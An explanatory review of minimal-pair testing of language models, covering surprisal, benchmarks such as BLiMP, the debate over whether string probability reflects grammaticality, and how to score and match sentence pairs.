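# Testing language models with minimal pairs: the psycholinguistic method, its controls and its limits for discourse

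## What is measured when a language model takes a psycholinguistic test?

Minimal-pair testing measures what a language model has learned about language. A researcher writes two texts that differ only in the property under test, so that speakers accept one and reject the other. The model passes the item if it gives the acceptable text a higher probability than the other. Linguists have long argued from such pairs, and psycholinguists, who study how people process language, build experiments around them. Computational linguists began applying the design to neural networks around 2016, first to test grammar within a sentence, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, and later to test relations between sentences, such as whether a pronoun has anything to refer to.

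### Probability and surprisal

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, contrasts these left-to-right models with masked models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. Jumelet works mostly with left-to-right models, partly because people also take in language one word after another.

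Probabilities for single tokens yield a probability for a whole text by the chain rule. The probability of the first token is multiplied by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(The woman plays) = P(The) × P(woman | The) × P(plays | The woman)

These products soon become tiny, so researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability given the text before it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 8 is 2 multiplied by itself three times. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, a certain token 0 bits, and an impossible one infinitely many. Here is a full sentence with invented round numbers:

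| Token | Probability given the text before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| woman | 1/128 | 7 bits |
| plays | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| the | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| guitar | 1/8 | 3 bits |

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the whole sentence has a surprisal of 24 bits, or a probability of about one in 17 million. Each additional bit halves the probability.

### Where the idea comes from

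Psycholinguists study how people analyse sentences by asking them to judge the sentences or by timing them as they read word by word. In both cases they compare closely matched sentences, so that a difference in response has only one likely cause. The best-known materials are garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into an analysis that a later word rules out. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and stumble at "fell", because the sentence means that the horse that was raced past the barn fell.

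Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that the time a reader spends on a word is proportional to its surprisal. The paper uses a small probabilistic grammar, with most of the rule probabilities estimated from a sample of parsed text. Under this grammar, no word before "fell" in "the horse raced past the barn fell" has a surprisal above 1 bit. "Fell" has 5.9 bits because it rules out the analysis in which "raced" is the main verb, and all of that analysis's probability is lost at once. Similarly, "resigned" has a surprisal of 6.7 bits in "the banker told about the buy-back resigned", but 5.9 in "the banker who was told about the buy-back resigned", where "who was" rules out the wrong analysis early.

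In *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, Levy (2007) asked why difficulty should follow surprisal rather than some other quantity. Levy described a reader halfway through a sentence as holding a probability distribution over all the complete structures the sentence might have. A new word eliminates some of these structures and redistributes their probability among the rest. Levy defined the difficulty of the word as the size of this revision, measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The probability of every surviving structure rises by the same factor, 1 divided by the probability of the word. The relative entropy is therefore the logarithm of that factor, which is the surprisal.

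Levy's formula includes the context outside the sentence as well as the earlier words within it, so in principle it covers the influence of previous sentences. In the formula, a reader's grammar affects predicted difficulty only through the probabilities of words, so two systems with quite different inner workings but the same word probabilities predict the same reading times. This justifies substituting a neural network for the reader's unknown expectations, and *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) describes this as the usual practice. For the same reason, surprisal by itself cannot show how a system arrived at its probabilities.

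Evidence broadly supports the link between surprisal and human reading times. If surprisal is the right measure, halving a word's probability should slow readers by the same amount whatever the starting probability. In an example from the review *Prediction in reading*, a drop from 0.1 to 0.05 should slow them as much as a drop from 1 to 0.5. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) found this logarithmic pattern across diverse reading datasets. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that this evidence consists of more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets, and cites a separate study in which surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages.

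However, within a family of models, surprisals from the larger, better language models fit reading times worse. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reviews evidence that a word's frequency helps predict reading time even after accounting for a neural model's surprisal. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) examines garden-path sentences with an established procedure, which estimates from ordinary sentences how much reading time goes with a given surprisal and then applies that rate to garden-path sentences. If surprisal alone explained reading time, the rate would carry over, but people slow down more than the models' surprisals predict.

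These mismatches matter a lot when a model is used to explain reading, but less for minimal pairs, which test only whether the model's probabilities move in the right direction when one property changes. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) made this explicit in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, where they used surprisal as the counterpart of reading time to probe a network's expectations, not to model human reading difficulty.

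### One pair, from stimulus to verdict

Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, illustrate the procedure with a pair in the format of SyntaxGym, a toolkit for tests of this kind:

- The woman plays the guitar.
- The woman play the guitar.

Experimental psychologists would call this one item in two conditions, match and mismatch. Before running the model, the researcher divides each sentence into regions ("The woman", then the verb, then "the guitar") and writes down the prediction that the verb should have a higher surprisal in the mismatch condition. The verb is the critical region, where the two conditions should differ.

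The model then processes "The woman" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that "plays" receives 1/256, as in the table above, and "play" receives 1/4096. Their surprisals are 8 and 12 bits, so "play" is more surprising, as predicted, and the model passes the item. The low probability of "plays" does not count against the model, because dozens of other verbs could follow "The woman" and the test only compares "plays" with "play". If the two probabilities were swapped, the model would fail the item, even if it writes fluently.

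One item proves little, because a model might favour "plays" for some reason specific to those words. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, who call the method the "Psycholinguistic Assessment Paradigm" in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, therefore use suites of typically 20 to 40 items with the same structure and different words. Accuracy is the share of items on which the prediction holds. A model that passes 34 of 40 items scores 85%, and one that assigned probabilities at random would score about 50%.

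A high score can mislead if all the subjects are singular, because a model that always prefers verbs in "-s" would pass every item. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), a model gets credit for an agreement item only if it prefers the right verb after both the singular and the plural subject, so a model that always prefers "-s" scores zero. A fuller treatment of scoring would also cover how to combine surprisals over several words and what else the two conditions must share.

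The researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to sentences, without asking it any questions. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) object that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its grammar. To answer correctly, the model must also know what the word "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions truthfully. They imagine a model whose training text never contained that word: it could have learned the same linguistic structure as any other model and still be unable to reply. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem but introduces another, since a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar.

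### From agreement errors to BLiMP

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), the first well-known study of this type, used a harder version of the guitar sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", but the noun just before it, "cabinet", is singular. The paper calls such an intervening noun an attractor. A model that merely matches the verb to the nearest noun will get these sentences wrong. Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained a recurrent neural network, the leading architecture of the time, to predict from the preceding words whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It erred in only 0.83% of cases overall. The error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones when the last noun before the verb was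 an attractor, and to 17.6% when there were four attractors.

A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard cases, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach this rule. About two years later, work with a different next-word model showed that the rule can be learned from prediction alone.

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates instead of taking sentences from a corpus, which gave them control over the wording. They also compared whole sentences, whereas earlier studies had compared single verbs. Some violations require this because the error comes from a combination of words. "No students have ever lived here" is fine, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not, because "most" and "ever" don't fit together. Human participants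 saw both members of each pair and chose the better one, so people and models faced the same task. The recurrent network reached 94% on simple agreement but struggled with more complex constructions, where people did much better.

*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) tested four networks in the way psycholinguists test people. One test used 32 items modelled on a reading study, such as "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". Without a comma after "scratched", readers at first think the dog scratched the vet. All four networks had a higher surprisal at "took off" when the comma was missing, so each had, in some form, built up an expectation that the verb overturned. The study also replaced "scratched" with "struggled", which takes no object and so should not mislead anyone. Only the two networks with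 large training sets showed a smaller effect of the missing comma after "struggled". Testing only whether a missing comma raised surprisal would have hidden this difference between the networks.

*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), turned scattered experiments into a standard test. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, grouped into 12 categories that range from agreement to the placement of words like "ever". Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one of them. To check the labels, the team had 20 people judge each of five pairs from every set. The majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals 88.6%. GPT-2, the best model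 tested, scored 81.5%, and a simple model based on five-word sequences scored 61.2%. These figures are now dated, but the design has lasted. The general benchmark *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) adopted it, with pairs such as "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores".

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for their low structural diversity and implausible content. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the second criticism, noting that a sentence like "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but equally odd in both members of its pair, so the oddity cancels out. Comparing the two sentences does not correct for the lack of diversity, so a BLiMP score is mainly evidence about short sentences of the kind that the templates produce.

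Another difficulty is that other languages may lack the rule under test. Arabic verbs, for example, do not take plural forms when they come before their subject, so a model is right to prefer the singular there. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) therefore uses corpus data to estimate whether a language has a given kind of agreement before making pairs to test it by changing the inflection of one word.

### Grammatical, acceptable, felicitous

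So far "acceptable" has covered several properties that linguists distinguish. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language allow it. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical although it makes no sense and nobody had any reason to say it.

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language and acceptable if speakers judge it good. Some grammatical sentences are not acceptable. "The manuscript that the author who the editor disliked sent in was poor" breaks no rule, but few people accept it at first hearing. In unpublished data that Futrell and colleagues cite in their 2018 paper, people asked to complete doubly nested sentences like this one did so grammatically only about 40 to 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for sentences with a single level of nesting. Sentences with agreement errors are both ungrammatical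 and unacceptable, so researchers who test models on them seldom have to specify which property they are measuring.

A sentence is felicitous if it fits its context, and this cannot be settled by looking at the sentence alone. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, give the following pair, where the mark # flags a sentence that is odd in its place:

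- John owns a dog. It has a red collar.
- John doesn't own a dog. # It has a red collar.

All four sentences are grammatical and acceptable on their own. The second text goes wrong because the negated sentence doesn't introduce a dog for "it" to refer to. Linguists study such relations between sentences under the name "discourse".

In the guitar pair, the words before the critical region were the same and the verb changed. The method also applies here, but the context changes and the continuation, the text whose probability the researcher measures, stays the same word for word. A model that is sensitive to the contrast should give "It has a red collar" a higher probability after the first context than after the second. The critical region also grows from a word to a sentence, because "it" alone doesn't show whether the continuation refers to a dog. For example, "John doesn't own a dog. It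 is not a big deal" is felicitous because "it" does not refer to a dog.

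## Why should a difference in probability reveal knowledge of language?

A model's preference for one member of a minimal pair is evidence of linguistic knowledge only if probability is related to the rules of the language, and linguists have warned since the 1950s that a sentence's probability may not match its grammaticality. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was very improbable in 1957, but English speakers find only its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", ungrammatical. Chomsky expected that ranking word sequences of a given length by their statistical resemblance to English would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout the list.

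An ungrammatical sentence can also be more probable than a grammatical one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a sentence about a key too rusty to fit into its keyhole. The first contains an agreement error, but people often make such errors, so it is almost certainly more likely to appear in a text than the second, which is grammatical but describes an unusual situation.

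Two objections to probability tests arise from this. In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir argued that the distinction between the likely and the grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. In 2024 the linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, there should be a threshold with good sentences above it and bad ones below. People can judge a single sentence without comparing it to another, so on this view a model that needs a matched partner for each sentence is already unlike a person. Hu and colleagues discuss both objections and answer them with an account of where a sentence's probability comes from.

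### Messages and errors

The account begins with how a sentence gets into a corpus, a large collection of text. Someone has a message to convey. They either put it into words as the grammar requires or make an error on the way. The probability of a string of words therefore depends on how often people want to convey its message and on whether an error occurred in expressing it:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

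Here s is the string, m is a message, and g is 1 if the person expressed the message without error and 0 if they made an error. From right to left, the formula multiplies the probability that someone wants to convey m, the probability that they do or do not make an error, and the probability that the result is exactly s. It then sums these products over all messages and both values of g, because different messages, expressed with or without error, can produce the same string.

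A "message" here is a meaning together with a choice among the ways of expressing it, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" convey different messages about the same event. Each message therefore has exactly one grammatical sentence. A string is grammatical if it expresses some message without error, and ungrammatical if people can produce it only by error. On this account, Chomsky's sentence is both grammatical and improbable because it correctly expresses a message that hardly anyone wants to convey.

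Errors need a probability too. Let ε (epsilon) be the small probability that a person makes an error, and K the number of different errors they could make, which Hu and colleagues treat as equally likely. Now take a grammatical sentence s and a string s′ that is one error away from it, such as "The woman plays the guitar" and "The woman play the guitar". To produce s, a person must have the message and make no error. To produce s′, they must have the same message, make an error, hit on this particular error out of K, and then make no further one:

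P(s) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(s′) ≈ P(m) × ε × 1/K × (1 − ε)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(m) and (1 − ε), which occur in both:

P(s) / P(s′) ≈ K / ε

The ratio depends only on how rare errors are and how many different errors are possible. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 possible errors (K) and people make an error in one sentence out of a hundred (ε). Then K / ε is 100 / 0.01, or 10,000. The grammatical sentence is 10,000 times as probable as its partner, and its surprisal is lower by log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

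The gap is the same 13.3 bits whether the message is commonplace or bizarre. The BLiMP paper uses this reasoning informally to defend odd sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers". The derivation shows which assumptions the defence requires.

### One moon or several

The cancellation works only if both strings come from the same message. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings formed by choosing "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigns these three lower surprisal on average than the other five. But it assigns higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

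People talk about one moon far more often than about several, and "The moon emerge" is most likely a slip for "The moon emerges", so its probability comes mainly from the single-moon message. With the invented numbers above, the string is about one ten-thousandth as probable as that message. If people want to talk about one moon more than ten thousand times as often as about several, "The moon emerge" will therefore be more probable than "The moons emerge", even for a model that has the grammar exactly right.

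"The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by only one word, and Hu and colleagues count them as one of the seven minimal pairs in this small world. Yet their formal definition also requires that the ungrammatical string almost certainly be a failed attempt at the grammatical one's message. This pair does not meet that requirement, because "The moon emerge" should be paired with "The moon emerges". A researcher who matched sentences only by counting changed words would record a failure of grammar when the pairing was at fault.

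The same thing can happen with more ordinary sentences. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but "he" is a far more common subject than "Cordelia". A model that gives the second sentence the higher probability may therefore still know how "herself" works. Hu and colleagues warn that studies with loosely matched pairs can underestimate a model for this reason, and they name *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) as an example.

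### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the account and tested them on about 204,000 English and 76,000 Chinese sentence pairs. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, from 2024, for the English pairs and two models trained on Chinese text for the Chinese pairs.

The first prediction is that if the probabilities of both sentences in a pair depend on the same message, their log probabilities will rise and fall together from pair to pair. If grammaticality alone determined probability, every ungrammatical sentence would have the same near-zero probability. The two log probabilities were strongly correlated in both languages and for all the models. The correlation should also weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning. The team measured the distance between the sentences with a separate model that represents similar meanings by similar lists of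 numbers, then sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance. The correlation generally fell as the distance grew.

This test would be hard for a language model to fail, because two sentences that differ in only one word will have similar total surprisal under almost any model, including one that has learned no grammar. The result does rule out the idea that ungrammatical strings all have the same near-zero probability.

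The second, more demanding prediction is that differences in log probability within matched pairs should correlate with differences in human ratings. People's ratings of a sentence reflect both how plausible its message is and how badly the wording expresses it. Plausibility is the same for both sentences in a matched pair, so subtracting one rating from the other should leave the effect of the error, as should subtracting one log probability from the other. The test used 1,883 English pairs, most of them from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. Participants in earlier studies had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale.

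Many of these pairs were not usefully matched. One paired a sentence about apples that fell to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in wording. Among the rest, the pairs that people rated further apart also tended to differ more in log probability, in both languages. So a model's probabilities contain some information about how bad an error seems to people, as well as which sentence is better.

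The prediction requires a looser account than the derivation above. If K and ε were the same everywhere, every pair one error apart would show the same gap, and those gaps could not correlate with anything. The correlation has to come from errors that differ in rarity, or from pairs that contain more than one error.

The correlation between human and model differences should have weakened as the members of a pair grew less alike in meaning. It did so in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the English pairs cover a wider range of distances, that Chinese speakers' ratings reflect somewhat different factors, or that the model that measured similarity in Chinese was poorer. The small sample may also explain the result, because ten groups drawn from 213 pairs contain at most about 20 pairs each, too few for a stable correlation.

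### Why one threshold fails

The third prediction answers the demand for a threshold. Suppose that one message has a surprisal of 20 bits, a probability of about one in a million, and another has 40 bits, about one in a trillion. With the invented gap of 13.3 bits, the correct and faulty versions come out as follows:

| Message | Correct sentence | Sentence with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 bits | 33.3 bits |
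| Rare | 40 bits | 53.3 bits |

In each row the correct sentence is clearly less surprising than the faulty one, so a model with these numbers would pass both items. But no single cut-off separates the correct sentences from the faulty ones. It would have to be above 40 bits to accept the correct version of the rare message and below 33.3 bits to reject the faulty version of the common one.

Researchers measure this kind of separation with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores better than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The four sentences allow four such comparisons, and the grammatical sentence scores better in three, so the AUC is 0.75 even though the model ranks both pairs correctly.

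Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from English datasets and computed the AUC for raw log probability and for four corrected versions of it. No AUC exceeded 0.75. The best scores were mean log probability and SLOR, both of which correct for sentence length. The same models chose the right member of a matched pair about 80% of the time. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the grammatical sentence scores higher, so the two are comparable, and the advantage of matching is modest on these data. The tests cover only GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. Hu and colleagues expect better models to separate unpaired sentences better, because a better model assigns less probability to errors and gives plausible messages more similar probabilities.

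No improvement to a model can make every grammatical sentence more probable than an ungrammatical one with nonzero raw probability, because the probabilities of all strings add up to 1. If "The woman play the guitar" has a surprisal of 28 bits, its probability is about one in 268 million, so at most about 268 million strings can be more probable. English has no longest sentence and therefore has infinitely many grammatical ones, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than this ungrammatical one.

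Hu and colleagues note a tension between the poor separation of grammatical and ungrammatical strings by probability and the fluency of these models, which almost always write grammatical sentences. Their account can explain both. If ε is 0.01, a model that writes by drawing strings according to their probability will produce an error in about one sentence out of a hundred. The same model can rank some common errors above some rare correct sentences, because writing fluently requires only that the errors have a small total probability.

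### Cold water and cold laptops

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) have since made their case with an experiment in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They started with 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and made four altered versions of each. In this example, the altered versions ended in "cold beer" (a less frequent phrase), "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd, but drinkable) and "cold laptops" (nonsensical). They reasoned that if probability measured grammaticality, "water cold" should stand out.

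The ungrammatical endings did not stand out in any of the eight models. Compared with them, the nonsensical endings were significantly more surprising in all eight models, and the merely odd endings were about as surprising in seven and more surprising in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare the usual minimal-pair study to inferring from a diner's look of disgust that a dish has too much salt. If the dishes differ only in salt, the look will track the salt perfectly. But too much oregano can produce the same look, so the look alone doesn't show that a dish is too salty.

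A minimal pair works like other controlled experiments. If a cook prepares two dishes that are identical except for the salt, and a diner grimaces at only one of them, the cook learns that the diner can taste salt. The cook could not use the same grimace to work out what is in an unknown dish. Likewise, a minimal pair tests whether a model responds to a difference that the researcher introduced, and the researcher must already know which sentence is grammatical.

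The account of messages and errors also explains the ranking. "A glass of cold laptops" is a correct expression of a very improbable message, and "a glass of water cold" is a faulty expression of a common one. Either can be more surprising, depending on whether the message is rarer than the error. But the account does imply that "water cold" should be more surprising than "cold water", and it was in all eight models.

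Leivada and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their work. They tested only one form of each type of oddity, and the noun-adjective order that is wrong in English is right in Spanish, so models trained on many languages may assign it too high a probability. Correcting for these would change the size of the gaps, but the threshold would still fail, since a sufficiently strange message can always be less probable than one with a small error.

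Leivada and colleagues accept that models assign lower probability to ill-formed sentences, but hold that this may show only a poor match with the forms in the training text and does not establish that the models have internalised a rule. They also maintain their objection that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. Hu and colleagues reply to this objection that a fair test must suit whoever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube. They consider asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical to be similarly unsuitable.

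Two studies from 2026 approach the disagreement by looking inside the models. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell whether a sentence was intact from a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. They trained the probe on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, and on copies in which they had randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They then applied it to sentences that linguists had written to illustrate grammatical rules. In English, the probe separated good from bad sentences better than probability did, both in pairs and unpaired. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but only one was plausible, probability did better than the probe, which suggests that the probe had picked up something closer to grammar than to general likelihood.

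Wang and colleagues trained a probe only on English and tested it on Dutch in four models. In all four, the probe separated unpaired sentences better than probability did, but probability did better on matched pairs. In the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, the AUC on unpaired sentences was 0.73 for the probe and 0.63 for probability, while accuracy on matched pairs was 84% for the probe and 86% for probability. One would expect this if probability carries a lot of information about a sentence's message and matching the pairs removes it. In Chinese, however, the probe did better on both measures.

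Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and took the difference as a direction of grammaticality. To test whether this direction merely tracked probability, they recomputed it from a skewed sample, in which the grammatical sentences came from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that tracked probability would have become far less accurate, but average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model.

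These findings count against Katzir's claim that the distinction is foreign to language models, at least for larger ones. The direction that Li and Kim found worked on 94% of the 67 BLiMP sets in their best model but on only 13% in their smallest. The findings do not provide the threshold that the critics wanted, because the probe with a fixed cut-off was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities within pairs. A probe also does not show that a model uses what the probe detects, since researchers supply the labels and the classifier finds whatever in the hidden states correlates with them. Li and Kim say that they have not established a link between their direction and any representation of sentence structure, which would be needed to speak of a rule.

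### What the argument assumes

Hu and colleagues state the assumptions behind the derivation. The most important is that the two sentences in a pair share a message, as the moons example shows. Errors must also be rare, and about equally rare for all messages. A message that requires several nested clauses may lead to more errors than a simple one, which would make the probability gap for that pair smaller.

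A further assumption is that mistakes do not account for most of a grammatical sentence's probability. "I except your offer" is grammatical, since "except" can mean "leave out", but most people who write it mean "accept". Its probability reflects a common message and a common mistake, so it is weak evidence about the message that the sentence correctly expresses. Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no nearby message is much more probable.

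The least realistic assumption is that all K errors are equally likely. People who write "The key to the cabinets" are far more likely to continue with "are" than to scramble the words. If half of all errors in such sentences are of this one kind, the factor of 1/100 becomes 1/2 and the gap shrinks from 13.3 bits to 7.6. The size of a gap is therefore hard to interpret, but its direction is much more robust. The grammatical sentence remains more probable as long as people who intend this message write it correctly more often than they make this particular error. This is a good reason to score items by which sentence is more probable, as most minimal-pair tests do. The argument applies only when one member of the pair contains a grammatical error, so it doesn't cover "John doesn't own a dog. It has a red collar", which contains none.

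The account describes text that people produce, so it applies to a model only to the extent that the model has learned the probabilities of that text. Hu and colleagues consider this reasonable for moderately large models trained on internet text. Even so, a researcher testing a model has to reverse the account's reasoning and infer grammar from probability. A model that had only counted pairs of neighbouring words would prefer "The woman plays the guitar" to "The woman play the guitar" because "woman plays" is more common than "woman play", and it would pass that item without any notion of a subject. Those counts would not help it with "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the attractor "cabinet" comes right before the verb. A preference is evidence for a rule only to the extent that the items exclude simpler explanations, such as word-pair counts.

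## How is a pair scored, and what must be held constant?

A model can pass a minimal pair without having learned the rule, or fail one despite having learned it. To guard against both errors, researchers decide before running the model which tokens to score and what to keep the same in both texts.

### Whole sentences or critical regions

BLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences, while SyntaxGym compares surprisals at a critical region. In the guitar pair, the choice of method matters only because of "the guitar". "The woman" comes before the verb, so it has the same surprisal in both sentences. The surprisal of "the guitar" can differ because it depends on everything before it, which includes an error in one of the sentences.

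Gallagher (2025), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Transformers via Treebank Querying*, argues against whole-sentence scores because they include words that have nothing to do with agreement. In "He take shelter under the roof", the surprisals of "shelter", "under", "the" and "roof" all depend on "take". Suppose that "takes" has 8 bits and "take" 10, but that the remaining words add 14 bits after "takes" and only 11 after "take". The model correctly prefers "takes" at the verb, yet the faulty sentence has the lower total surprisal, 21 bits against 22. Gallagher suspects that later words more often add to the penalty for the error, but the size of the distortion is unknown.

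Scoring only the verb can also mislead, because a later word can make the supposedly wrong form grammatical. The German sentence "Ich glaube, dass er das Buch liest" means "I believe that he reads the book". Replacing "liest" with "lesen" looks like an error, but the sentence could continue "lesen muss", which means "has to read". A left-to-right model has no access to what follows the verb, so it may be right to give "lesen" a high probability. Gallagher therefore excludes pairs in which some continuation would make the wrong form grammatical. A whole-sentence score avoids the problem, because the sentence ends before "muss" can appear.

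Words that consist of several tokens cause another difficulty. Suppose a model has a token for "jog" but builds "jogs" from "jog" and "s". The probability of "jogs" is then the probability of "jog" multiplied by the probability of "s" after it, so it can never exceed that of "jog". If only the verb is scored, the model cannot prefer "The guy jogs every day" to "The guy jog every day", however well it has learned the rule. The token "jog" also begins "jogging", so its probability covers all three words. Scoring only the first token produces a tie, because both verbs share it. It helps to sum the log probabilities of all the verb's tokens and the word after it, because "jog" followed by "every" can no longer turn into "jogs".

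In *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021) summed the scores of the tokens in each critical region. When the region was a sentence-final noun, they included the full stop so that the noun could not be the start of a longer phrase.

### Sums, means and SLOR

If a region or sentence contains several tokens, their surprisals must become one number. Adding them up gives the surprisal of the whole string. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the mean surprisal. The two rules can disagree only when the texts differ in length, as in this invented pair:

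| | Tokens | Total surprisal | Mean surprisal | Surprisal from word frequency alone | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 4 | 12 bits | 3.0 bits | 40 bits | 7.0 |
| Sentence B | 6 | 15 bits | 2.5 bits | 54 bits | 6.5 |

The sum favours A and the mean favours B, but neither rule is right in general. Each extra token adds zero or more bits of surprisal, so the sum tends to favour the shorter text. The mean can favour the longer text, because a token that the model predicts with certainty adds 0 bits to the sum but lowers the mean. Padding a sentence with predictable words therefore improves its mean score.

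The last column is the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which corrects for word frequency as well as length:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log P₁(s)] / |s|

P(s) is the model's probability for the sentence, |s| is its length, and P₁(s) is the probability it would have if each word occurred independently at its usual frequency. The numerator measures how much more probable the sentence is under the model than its word frequencies alone would make it. For sentence A this is 40 minus 12 bits, or 28 bits, and dividing by 4 tokens gives 7. A higher SLOR is better, so A scores better than B on SLOR, as it does on the sum. If the words of B were slightly rarer, totalling 60 bits instead of 54, B would score 7.5, which is higher than A.

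SLOR was devised to make unpaired sentences comparable, with mixed results. Lau, Clark and Lappin, who popularised it, found that it predicted human ratings best, but *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that it did poorly with a different set of models. It also requires good estimates of token frequency, which take so much computation that Hu and colleagues restricted their comparison of scoring rules to English.

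Hu and colleagues' derivation for matched pairs concerns the probability of whole strings, which supports summing log probabilities. Many benchmarks nevertheless use the mean because their pairs differ in length, including *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese benchmark, and *CxMP* (2026), which tests the meanings of grammatical constructions. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark, cites three studies in which adjusting for length and frequency changed the results. A researcher whose conclusion holds under only one scoring rule should therefore say so.

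### What the two texts must share

Such corrections substitute for matching the texts. Length is the easiest property to match, and a pair from ZhoBLiMP shows what can happen when it differs. The Chinese for "He is a driver" is acceptable, but not without the word for "is". The faulty sentence is one word shorter, so a summed score favors it by the surprisal of the missing word. If that word's surprisal is 5 bits and its absence makes "driver" only 4 bits more surprising, the model fails the item.

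Matching the number of words is not always enough, because models assign probabilities to tokens. Ueda, Mita and Komachi, in the Japanese version of *Token-length Bias in Minimal-pair Paradigm Datasets* (2024), found that unequal token counts caused a bias across languages and datasets, and reduced it by matching the counts. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) reports that representing the same string as two tokens instead of one reliably lowers its log probability.

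Word frequency matters when the two texts contain different words. In the pair "The singer was lauded by the critics" and "The singer was laughed by the critics", the second sentence is ungrammatical, but "laughed" is a much more common word than "lauded", and a model might assign the second sentence a higher probability for that reason alone. One remedy is to choose words of similar frequency, but it is better to keep the critical region identical and change what comes before it. Mandarin, for instance, requires a classifier between a number and a noun, and the nouns for "song" and "album" take different classifiers. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured the surprisal of each noun after the right classifier and after the wrong one, so that each noun served as its own baseline. They also checked that the two nouns were about equally frequent in the training data.

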